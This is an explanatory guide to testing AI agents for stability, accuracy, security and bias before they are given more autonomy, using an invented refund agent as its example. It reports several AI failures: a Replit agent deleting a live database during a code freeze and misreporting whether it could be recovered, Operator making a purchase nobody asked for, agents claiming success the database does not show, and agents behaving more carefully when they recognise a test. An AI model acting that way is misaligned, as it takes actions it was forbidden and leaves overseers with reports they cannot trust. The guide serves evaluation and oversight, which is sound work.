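# Testing AI agents for stability, accuracy, security, bias and explainability before extending their responsibilities

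## What an AI agent is, and how to write down what it may do

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. A chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, while an agent can look up the order, compare it with the returns policy and send the money. Organisations often hand over work to agents in steps. The agent first drafts for a person, then acts with a person's approval, and later acts alone within limits. Before each step, somebody has to judge whether the agent is ready, which requires tests under conditions close to those of real use.

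The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it among the leading companies too. OpenAI defines agents by their independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic defines them by a model's direction of its own process and tool use. The paper also points out that people use the same word for a system that calls a tool on request and for one that pursues a goal over many steps. This matters more to a tester than the choice between definitions, because the two kinds of system need different tests.

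### One refund request, step by step

An online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. (The retailer, its agent and all its figures are invented.) A customer writes that her $38 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

The model only takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot open a database or pay anybody on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. It puts together the customer's message, the retailer's written instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request: search orders, read the returns policy, open a photograph, issue a refund, send a message.

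The model first outputs a request to call the order search. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop then repeats. The order record shows a delivery six days ago, the policy allows 30 days for damaged goods, and the photograph shows the crack. The model outputs a request to refund $38 to the original card. Depending on the limits the retailer has set, the harness pays the refund, holds the request for a person, or refuses it. The model then writes a message to the customer, which the harness sends or queues.

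That whole attempt is one run, and the ordered record of what the agent did during it is the trajectory. A second run on the same request may go differently because a model's output varies between attempts. The agent might skip the photograph, or ask the customer for another. Testers keep the trajectory as well as the result because two runs can end in the same $38 refund even though the agent consulted the policy in only one of them.

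The result is found outside the conversation. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The result is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the kettle example, the result is whether $38 has left the retailer's account.

The harness has many functions in this account, and published descriptions often divide it into several components. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent: the model, its instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, controls, and logging. Controls and logging are new in the current version. Testers will want both on the list, since they have little to examine without a log.

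### When software acts

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes, and had given eleven separate warnings in capital letters. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

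The agent may have made its false statement about recovery because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, a detail SaaStr reports even though it calls the statement a lie. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" also calls for caution, because a model produces text like that when somebody asks it for a reason, and the text is not a record of what caused the deletion. SaaStr's account is more reliable about what made the deletion possible. Development work and live data shared one database, the agent had access to it, and Replit's software could not enforce the freeze, which existed only as an instruction in the conversation.

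In the other incident, an agent spent $31.43 on a grocery order that its user had not asked it to place. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works its own web browser, in January 2025. About two weeks later, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery services, which held his credit cards. By his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs at $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 plus a tip and fees. It then reported the total as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, dates the purchase to 7 February.

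OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model asked, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, in a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. In a separate trial of 100 everyday prompts without these safeguards, the model made 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

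*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents as cases where agents that looked capable in internal assessments failed in deployment. That seems only half right for Operator, because the assessment had found and measured the weakness, and OpenAI disclosed the figure when it released the product as a preview to a limited group of users. A miss rate of 8% may be tolerable for calendar entries, but it is harder to accept once the agent has access to a credit card.

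A reader has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent's error can affect the database or the card before anyone notices it. The agent's own report of the error may also be wrong, as it was in both cases here. Both agents had instructions not to do what they did, but they had the access to do it anyway. Any description of what an agent may do therefore has to cover its access as well as its instructions.

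### Five properties to test

Stability means that repeated runs of a task end the same way, that performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools change or when tools fail, and that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy is the share of runs that reach the correct result by permitted means. Security is the agent's resistance to people who try to turn it against its user or operator, for instance by hiding instructions in a customer's message. Absence of bias means the agent treats two cases the same if they differ only in a personal characteristic of the customer. Explainability means a person can find out afterwards which factors actually produced an outcome.

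An agent can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. An agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. One that pays the right refunds in 97% of runs may make most of its errors with customers who write in a second language. Existing frameworks each cover only some of the properties. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, but not resistance to deliberate attacks. The framework that supplies the rest of the vocabulary below does not cover fairness, explainability or the adequacy of cybersecurity. An organisation that cares about all five properties therefore has to combine tests from several sources, and it needs a single description of the agent for all the tests to refer to.

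### The scope as a claim that can fail

The five properties can only be measured for specified work. An agent may handle cases of cracked kettles accurately but get most disputes over gift cards wrong. So the first step is to write down the agent's scope: the tasks, actions, data and degree of independence it will have.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for this, the Agent Reliability Profile. The paper is a working draft, released for comment in September 2026. Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency (a US bank supervisor), works with MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the project. The group wrote the draft for banks but says other fields could use the form if their own experts worked out the details.

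A Profile makes a claim of fixed shape: this agent functions reliably at a stated autonomy tier, within a stated operating domain, for stated classes of action, under stated controls. In symbols, the scope of a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the tier, O the operating domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the controls. (The full Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results the agent must reach and a grade for who did the testing.)

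Every element can turn out to be false. The tier is wrong if the approval logs show reviewers approving everything without scrutiny, and the domain is wrong if the agent keeps working on a case that has left it. The action sets are wrong if the agent's credentials allow something outside the permitted set, and the controls are wrong if one is documented but missing from the running system. Some of these checks don't require running the agent, and Lemkin's project would have failed the one on credentials on the first day of the freeze.

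### Autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues adapt their scale from the levels of automated driving. They define each tier by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests; a person performs the task | Not applicable, since the person is the operator |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously |
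| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps within strict bounds; a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its bounds; asks for help when uncertain or when a defined trigger fires | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within its bounds without approval at the time; software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person hears of it afterwards |

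If nobody has specified a deployment's bounds or fallback, it gets the status U, for unprofiled. Hsu and colleagues treat this status as a finding that someone must fix, not as a low tier.

The line between T2 and T3 depends on how people behave. A retailer can configure its software so that a person must approve each refund, but if the log shows repeated approvals within two seconds, with no edits or rejections, Hsu and colleagues classify the deployment as T3 whatever the settings. They base this on a long line of automation research showing that people who supervise a competent machine grow slow and inattentive. The line between T3 and T4 depends on whether the system can stop safely by itself. A T4 agent with a tested safe state may therefore be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention, even though T4 is the higher tier.

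IMDA classifies autonomy by human involvement, from a person who reviews every action to one who only observes and may audit later. Both IMDA and the Profile separate autonomy from what IMDA calls action-space, which is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do.

### Operating domain and action classes

The operating domain is the setting in which the claim holds: the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. This idea also comes from cars, where a system may be safe only on a dry motorway. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate domains in finance and regard the list as open to additions. Refunds on kettles are not among them, so the retailer has to define its own domain. It might cover requests in English about goods that the retailer sold and delivered in the United States within the past 60 days, and exclude gift cards, goods from outside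 sellers and any message that mentions an injury. The agent has to recognise an excluded case and then stop, refuse or pass it on, so the test set needs cases from both inside and outside the domain.

The draft has twelve classes of action, in an order that reflects how hard each is to reverse and how much else it can trigger. The ratings below are from Hsu and colleagues, but the refund desk examples are invented.

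| Class | Example at a refund desk | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Open an order record | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Work out the refundable part of an order | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a reply for staff to edit | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Propose a refund; pass a case to the fraud team | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to the case | Reversible |
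| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close the case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Send the customer a message | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Put a hold on an order | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Pay the refund | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter who may sign in | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
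| A12 Delegate | Start another agent and give it a credential | Amplifying |

A deployment's entry on this axis lists the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and the prohibited list is as important to the claim as the permitted one. For example, Operator received a request for an A1 action and performed an A9 action.

On this axis alone, Hsu and colleagues rate an unsupervised agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They acknowledge that the ratings ignore data leaks. An agent that reads every customer's address and order history can do harm without writing any data. The draft therefore attaches six notes to the tier, on matters such as how sensitive the data is, how many people the agent affects and who is accountable for it.

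The classes are best treated as defaults. Deleting a database, for example, doesn't clearly fit any of them. It could count as a change to internal records, which is A5 and reversible, or as a change to the live system, which is closer to A11. Lemkin did get his records back, though for a while he had reason to believe he wouldn't. A tester should ask whether the organisation can undo each tool's effect, and whether the staff on duty know how.

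### Controls

The last axis records the controls that contain the agent. Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 such controls in six layers. Four of the layers apply to the refund agent; the other two concern only multi-agent systems and platforms on which staff build their own agents. In the model layer, the agent states its plan, signals doubt and declines work outside its domain. The tool layer limits the agent's credentials and caps the size and frequency of payments. The harness layer includes approval gates and a log of every tool call. The environment layer separates tests from live systems and makes it possible to roll back changes.

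Operator's confirmations relied largely on the model layer, since the model had to notice that a purchase was coming and ask about it. About one time in twelve, it did not. A gate in the harness that stops every call to a payment function is sturdier because it works whether or not the model notices the purchase. Replit's repair was sturdier in the same way. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while published apps use a separate one. The new planning-only mode is a weaker remedy for the original complaint because, in SaaStr's view, it would still not truly enforce a code freeze.

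### Why the claim belongs to a deployment

A test score applies to a model in a particular harness, so a result from one harness can't be relied on in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on that benchmark, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it ran in the standard harness. In another harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Handling refunds is very different from solving puzzles, and nobody should expect gaps this large on every task.

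Product names can also be ambiguous. OpenAI later moved Operator from its GPT-4o model to its o3 model but kept the version for outside developers on GPT-4o. A test report on "Operator" could therefore refer to either system.

Hsu and colleagues therefore attach the claim to a deployment, which they identify by the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the environment, the accountable owner and the date. A material change to any of these can invalidate the claim. An agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live credentials count as separate risks. A vendor's test results can support the claim but never replace it, because the vendor cannot know how the customer will configure the product.

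Their example is an agent that sorts out failed payments at a bank. The vendor's evaluation shows that it handles reconciliation reliably. The bank makes a narrower claim, which places the agent in tier T2, allows it to read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, and forbids it to move funds or contact customers. If the agent calls the payment function anyway, the bank's control software blocks the call and logs it.

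### The refund agent's four stages

The invented retailer wants to extend its agent's work in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Tier | Permitted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts replies, which staff edit and send | T0 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 2 | Proposes refunds, which a person approves | T2 | A1 to A4; A5 for case notes |
| 3 | Pays refunds of up to $50 alone | T3 | A1 to A7; A9 up to $50 |
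| 4 | Pays up to $500 alone and edits account details | T4 | A1 to A7; A9 up to $500; A11 for sign-in details |

Some of these assignments are judgement calls. Stage 1 is close to T1, which Hsu and colleagues illustrate with a bank employee who asks a tool for one client email, edits it and sends it. But the Stage 1 agent writes drafts without being asked and cannot send them, so T0 fits better. One of the draft's open research questions is how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent.

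In stage 2 the payment goes out under the reviewer's login. The agent has no credential for moving money, so A9 stays on its prohibited list. The tier is valid only as long as the reviewers really review the requests, and the workload makes that harder. Four reviewers sharing 10,000 requests over a month of 21 working days would each handle about 119 a day, which leaves about four minutes per request if they do nothing else.

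At stage 3 the agent moves money for the first time. The $50 cap limits the loss on each payment, but it doesn't make the payment reversible, so the class is A9. If the retailer held every refund for a day and let staff cancel it in the meantime, A8 would be defensible. Written out, the claim for this stage might read as follows:

- Tier: T3. The agent handles a request from first message to payment. A staff member takes over when the amount exceeds $50, when the agent signals doubt, or when a fraud warning appears.
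- Domain: requests in English about goods that the retailer sold and delivered in the United States within the past 60 days.
- Permitted: read orders and policy, calculate, draft, recommend, add case notes, close the case, message the customer about this request, refund up to $50 per order to the original card.
- Prohibited: refund to any other card or account, edit account details, issue gift cards, change permissions, start other agents.
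- Controls: a payment credential that rejects larger sums, a daily ceiling on total refunds, a log of every tool call, and a switch with which staff can stop payments.

The cap applies per order because an agent limited only on single payments could settle a $120 claim in three payments of $40. The daily ceiling limits the total paid across orders. With only the per-order cap, if the agent wrongly paid the maximum on one order for each of 10,000 requests in a month, the retailer would lose $500,000 at stage 3 and $5 million at stage 4.

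Stage 4 also lets the agent change account details, which don't all belong in one class. A new delivery address is an internal record that staff can change back (A5). A new email address or phone number may let whoever supplied it reset the password and control the account, so A11 is the more accurate label. The retailer also wants this stage to run overnight with no staff on duty. This makes it T4, meaning that when the agent cannot continue, the harness has to freeze the case, leave the money and the account as they were, and notify someone for the morning. Stage 4 therefore raises the cap tenfold, adds a new class of action and removes the human backup all at once. If its tests went badly, the retailer would have trouble telling which change was responsible.

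## Building a test setting that resembles production

To test any of its four stages, the retailer needs requests, customers, systems for the agent to act on, and things that go wrong. Live work would supply all of these, but a failed test could send real money to the wrong person. Testers can instead replay past cases, write scenarios, simulate customers, copy the live systems and inject faults. Most test settings combine several of these methods because each leaves gaps that others can fill.

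### Replayed past cases

The retailer already has thousands of old refund requests and its staff's decisions on them. In a replay, the agent gets the customer's original message, photographs and order record, and the tester compares its decision with the staff's. Real requests have misspellings and missing order numbers, and some describe two problems at once, details that invented test cases would not reproduce. A random sample of past requests also has a realistic mix of easy and hard cases, so it is a good guide to how often the agent will succeed at ordinary work.

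Replays work poorly for conversations. If the agent asks for a photograph where the employee asked for a receipt, the record contains no answer to that request. Replays are therefore better suited to stage 1, where the agent drafts a single reply, than to stage 3, where it runs the whole exchange.

Before testers reuse an old case, they have to restore the database to its state when the message arrived, because today's record for the cracked kettle shows a $38 refund, which would reveal the answer to the agent. The old decision may itself be wrong, or may have been right under a policy that has since changed, so a second employee should judge a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Old cases also can't show how customers will behave once they learn that software pays claims under $50 within a minute.

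### Written scenarios

Testers have to write test cases for situations that are too rare to turn up in a sample of records or haven't happened yet. Hsu and colleagues call for a balanced set that covers both normal work and conditions likely to cause failure. The types below follow their list, but the examples are invented.

| Scenario type | Example at the refund desk | What the agent should do |
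|---|---|---|
| Routine | A kettle arrives cracked, and the photograph is clear | Pay $38 |
| Difficult | The customer bought two kettles in separate orders and doesn't say which one broke | Ask before paying |
| Out of scope | The customer mentions that the kettle burned her hand | Stop and pass the case to staff |
| Conflicting instructions | The returns policy allows 30 days for damaged goods, but a note in the case file says 14 | Ask staff which rule applies |
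| Stale data | The order record does not yet show a refund that staff paid an hour ago | Check the payment record first |
| Tool failure | The payment function returns an error | Find out whether the money left before trying again |
| Delayed handover | The agent asks for a person, and nobody answers for three hours | Hold the case, tell the customer and pay nothing |

Hostile messages also belong in the test set, though they need their own methods. For handovers, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asked for help, how long the person takes to respond and then to understand the case, what information the person receives, and what the agent does in the meantime.

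The difficult cases are worth building systematically. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one way to do this in SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving emails, meetings and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with the same subject, so the agent should ask which one. The tasks come from 47 templates, each of which yields four or five tasks with the same trap but different names, records and wording. The statistical analysis therefore uses the template, not the task, as its unit. Similarly, if the retailer rewords the cracked kettle case twenty times, the result is closer to one test than to twenty.

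A balanced test set does not match the proportions of requests in production, so its plain average can be misleading. As a hypothetical example, if 90% of real requests are routine and the agent gets 98% of those right, but only 70% of the difficult remainder, its success rate in production would be 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%. On a test set with equal numbers of both types, it would be 84%. Testers should report each type separately and, if they want an overall figure, weight the results by each type's share of production requests.

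Written scenarios contain only the problems their writers thought of. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, make this point about fixed tests in general. They also warn against the tempting habit of editing the agent's instructions to fix each failed case. After enough edits, the score reflects how well the developers know the test. They recommend writing two sets of test cases before building the agent, using one during development and withholding the other for the final measurement.

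### Simulated customers

A simulated customer provides the customer's side of the conversation, which a replay lacks. It is a second language model instructed to play a particular person with a particular goal. The best-known example is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each setting has a database, a written policy, and tools, some of which only read records while others change them.

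In one airline example, the customer wants to change a basic-economy ticket. The agent looks up the booking and finds that the policy forbids changes to such tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours, so it offers to cancel and rebook. The customer chooses only to cancel, and the agent does so. A program then compares the final database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

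The retailer could copy nearly every part of this design. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), each task has to specify the customer's situation, the starting state of the database, the behaviour that the policy calls for and, where available, the expected tool calls.

The simulated customer is the least realistic part of the test setting. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people role-play the customer in 165 tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. The team also ran the same tasks and agent with 31 models as simulated customers. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to give full details at the start, stay polite and work around the agent's mistakes instead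 of complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

More capable models did not consistently simulate customers more realistically. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the human data made some behaviours more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of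 the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Some of this may be chance, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. The simulator also matched some people better than others. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the agent's success rates with the simulator differed from those with people by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

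Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for about half of the failures with simulated customers but only a quarter of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. That difference is probably partly an artefact, because the participants in both studies were playing a role from written instructions, which they could misread in a way that real customers can't misread their own wishes.

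So the size of the gap may not carry over to a refund desk, but the retailer should still treat a score from simulated customers as optimistic. If the gap were 14 points, the widest that Zhou and colleagues found, about 1,400 more requests a month would fail than the simulation predicted. They advise using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. Paid testers who have recently returned something would be better than the retailer's own support staff, who know the policy too well.

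Simulated customers make mistakes of their own, such as inventing a postcode or ending the conversation early, and the agent's score will reflect these mistakes unless they are recorded separately. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, uses a model to record them.

### Copies of the live systems

The agent also needs systems to act on. The easier option is a stand-in for each tool, such as a payment function that always reports success. A copy of the live systems takes more work, but it includes the real record formats, the incomplete fields and the payment service's reasons for rejecting a card.

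A copy also lets testers check the agent's permissions, provided that these match the live ones. An agent with an administrator's login will complete tasks in the test that the live system would block, and one with read-only access can't show what damage it could do. Only a test can establish what the agent's access really allows, because documents may be wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the case of a policy that specifies read-only access while the actual credential can write.

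In tests of this kind, software between the agent and its tools controls which actions go through. The retailer could, for instance, let refund requests reach a test account at the payment service while blocking messages to real customers.

A copy of production still lacks other people working on the same records at the same time, and fraudsters learning from what the agent paid last week. Its data also goes out of date. Real names and addresses need masking, which may remove the unusual values, such as a surname with an apostrophe, that cause errors in production.

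### Injected faults

Test systems tend to be more reliable than production systems, so testers add faults deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool, login and connection faults with a probability of 20%. In separate runs, they renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models coped with both, but the team cautions that its changes covered only part of what agents encounter in practice.

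Random faults are also easier for an agent to handle than many real ones. A payment service may be down for a whole morning, or it may pay the $38 but fail to confirm it, so that an agent that sensibly tries again pays twice. A tester has to write that second fault deliberately, then check for a double payment in the payment records instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

### Errors in the test itself

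A test can resemble production closely and still produce wrong scores. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task in τ-bench. In one shop task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy demands a different option. In an airline task, it required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation and the customer wanted neither. Instructions were also incomplete in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the answer key accepted only one of them. The team estimated that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop, however good the agent.

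Based on this audit, Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 airline tasks as faulty and used the remaining 26. Accuracy rose substantially across the agents they tested, and so did calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. Better calibration is expected, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. However, with only 26 tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score, and the remaining tasks may be easier than those removed.

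Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks instead, which changed the ranking of their three models. GPT-5 scored lowest on the original airline tasks (45.3%) and highest on the corrected ones (78.9%).

The scoring method also had a weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that never opens the booking also passes. The retailer will have the same problem with every refund the agent should deny. It can require the trajectory to show that the agent opened the order, and the final message to give the reason for the denial. It can also run a do-nothing agent through its own test set, which costs almost nothing and shows how many tasks an agent can pass without acting.

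The successors to τ-bench keep its basic design. τ²-bench (2025) lets the simulated customer use tools as well, and adds a telecoms setting. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench still contained the faulty airline and shop tasks. Researchers still use those two settings, including in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), partly because the tools that change data are clearly separate from those that only read it. *FraudBench* (2026) describes another successor, τ-Knowledge, in which a banking agent must find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. In FraudBench itself, a caller tries to trick the agent, so refusing or escalating may be correct. This is closest to what the retailer will face at stage 4, when its agent can edit account details.

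### The same model in a different harness

A newer model's score on ARC Prize's puzzles still depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

The effect is less uniform on customer-service tasks. SABER, the system Cuadron and colleagues' paper is named after, extends the harness. Before any action that changes a record, it repeats the relevant rules and asks the customer to confirm. It also condenses earlier parts of the conversation. With SABER, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 62.6% on the original airline tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 82.3% to 81.0% on the corrected shop tasks, so a change that improves one model may not help another. The gains may also depend partly on the simulated customer, which reliably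 reads each request for confirmation, whereas a real person might tap "yes" without reading it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored only 30.0% on the 50 airline tasks in a general-purpose harness. Other settings may have differed too, but a capable model scored below the 38% that an agent would get for doing nothing, which reflects the test setup more than the model. A harness can also inflate a score. In December 2025 the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page announced that one harness's results had been removed because its demonstration file contained examples from the test.

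The company that runs the model can also affect test results. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page compares providers on the airline tasks while holding the policy, simulator and grading fixed. The retailer should therefore test with the provider it will use in production.

### When the model recognises a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. An agent that acts more carefully for that reason will look safer in testing than it is in production. Test data is often easy to spot. To illustrate how simulated customers write, Zhou and colleagues give a message that contains a full name, an example.com address, an order number and a date all at once.

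Testers can search the trajectories for such remarks, but finding none proves little, since a model may detect the signs without writing about them. The retailer can learn more by running the same cases twice, once with obvious test data and once with realistic names, irregularly spaced dates and the usual errors. If the agent consults the returns policy in 98% of the first runs and 90% of the second (invented figures), 98% is not a safe estimate for production. Shadow running, in which the agent decides live cases without acting on them, is a further check because the requests are real.

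Public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it is older than τ-bench. Keeping test scenarios private reduces this risk.

### A statement of the remaining differences

Some differences between test and production will remain, and anyone who relies on the result needs to know about them. Hsu and colleagues would have each result state how closely the test matched the deployment in its tools, data, policies, permissions, response times, failure conditions and population, together with any known differences. It helps to add which way each difference probably pushes the score. For stage 3, the retailer's statement might look like this, with all details invented:

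| Aspect | In the test | In production | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, harness, provider, tools and policy | Versions in use on 1 November | The same until the next update | None until something changes |
| Customers | Simulated in 900 runs, paid testers in 100 | Real customers | Too high; success was 9 points lower with the testers |
| Mix of cases | Equal numbers of each type | Mostly routine | Too low unless weighted |
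| Data | Masked copy, three weeks old | Live records | Unclear; masking removed unusual names |
| Permissions | Same limits, on a test payment account | $50 cap and daily ceiling | None, if the live settings match |
| Response times | Under a second | Up to 20 seconds at busy times | Too high |
| Failures | One tool at a time | Sometimes a whole service for hours | Too high |
| Handover | Staff waiting for the test cases | Staff busy with other work | Too high |

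The last row is the most urgent to fix because at stage 3 a staff member is the agent's only fallback. Staff who know a test is under way will answer faster than usual, so the retailer can repeat the handover scenarios unannounced during a normal shift.

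## Measuring task accuracy

To measure accuracy, testers must determine whether each run succeeded. The agent's closing message is unreliable evidence, though it is the easiest to collect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by agents built on eight models. In nearly half of the failed airline and shop runs, the agent reported a success that was not reflected in the database. Across all settings, these false reports made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the request should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

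In the telecoms setting, where the simulated customer can see whether the repair worked, the share was only 3%. Advani treats this as a hint because it comes from a single setting. A customer waiting for a refund can't see right away whether it was paid, and may not notice a missing payment until her next bank statement.

### Reading the result from the ledger

Suppose the refund agent ends the kettle case with "refund issued". The correct result is one refund of $38 to the original card. The payment ledger might show something else (all details invented):

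| Ledger after the run | A likely cause | What the check has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | The payment call failed, and the agent ignored the error | Whether a refund exists |
| Two refunds of $38 | The first payment went through unconfirmed, and the agent tried again | The number of refunds on the order |
| One refund of $46 | The agent added an $8 delivery charge that the policy excludes | The amount |

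A check that only confirms a refund exists would pass the last two cases. The check should also confirm that nothing else changed, such as the delivery address or another order. It should use the payment service's record, because the agent can write "refunded" in the case notes even if no money moved. Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, also advises engineers to verify the state the agent changed rather than rely on its account of the work.

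### Programs, people and language models as graders

A program can compare ledger entries, but it can't easily judge whether an apology is suitable or whether a photograph shows a crack. The retailer needs people or a second language model to make those judgments.

| Grader | Cost | What it can cover | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Time to write it, then almost nothing per run | Anything the systems record: amounts, cards, the order of tool calls | Fails valid alternatives; passes a right result reached the wrong way; repeats mistakes in the answer key |
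| Person | Minutes per run | Nearly everything, including tone and judgement | Tires; disagrees with other people |
| Language model | Seconds and a small fee per run | Any text in the trajectory | Passes confident messages; misses faults in tool calls |

*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further errors that model graders make when they compare trajectories. Graders may favour the longer trajectory even if its extra steps add nothing, or overlook a wrong value in a tool call or a call to a tool that does not exist.

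People are not a perfect standard either. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in failed runs and agreed on 86.8% of decisions. A model's labels matched theirs 88.0% of the time on average, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

Many teams combine graders. Jackson and Khan describe an agent that compared rental prices between New York's boroughs and ran a statistical test with an invented sample size of five, the number of boroughs. The code ran without errors, but the test was meaningless. To catch such mistakes, they used a program to check the numbers and collected three model verdicts on the method. A run passed only if the numbers were correct and a majority of the verdicts were favorable.

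Combining votes from several models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *GAUGE* (2026) tested whether model graders could pick the better of two nearly equal customer-service agents. The best single grader chose wrongly in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%, and the average of four graders did no better. Declining to rank the closest pairs halved the error rate on the rest.

### Checking a model grader against people

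Before relying on a model grader, the retailer should have people label a random sample of runs without seeing the model's verdicts. Here is an invented result for 200 runs:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the run correct | 164 | 6 | 170 |
| People judge the run wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

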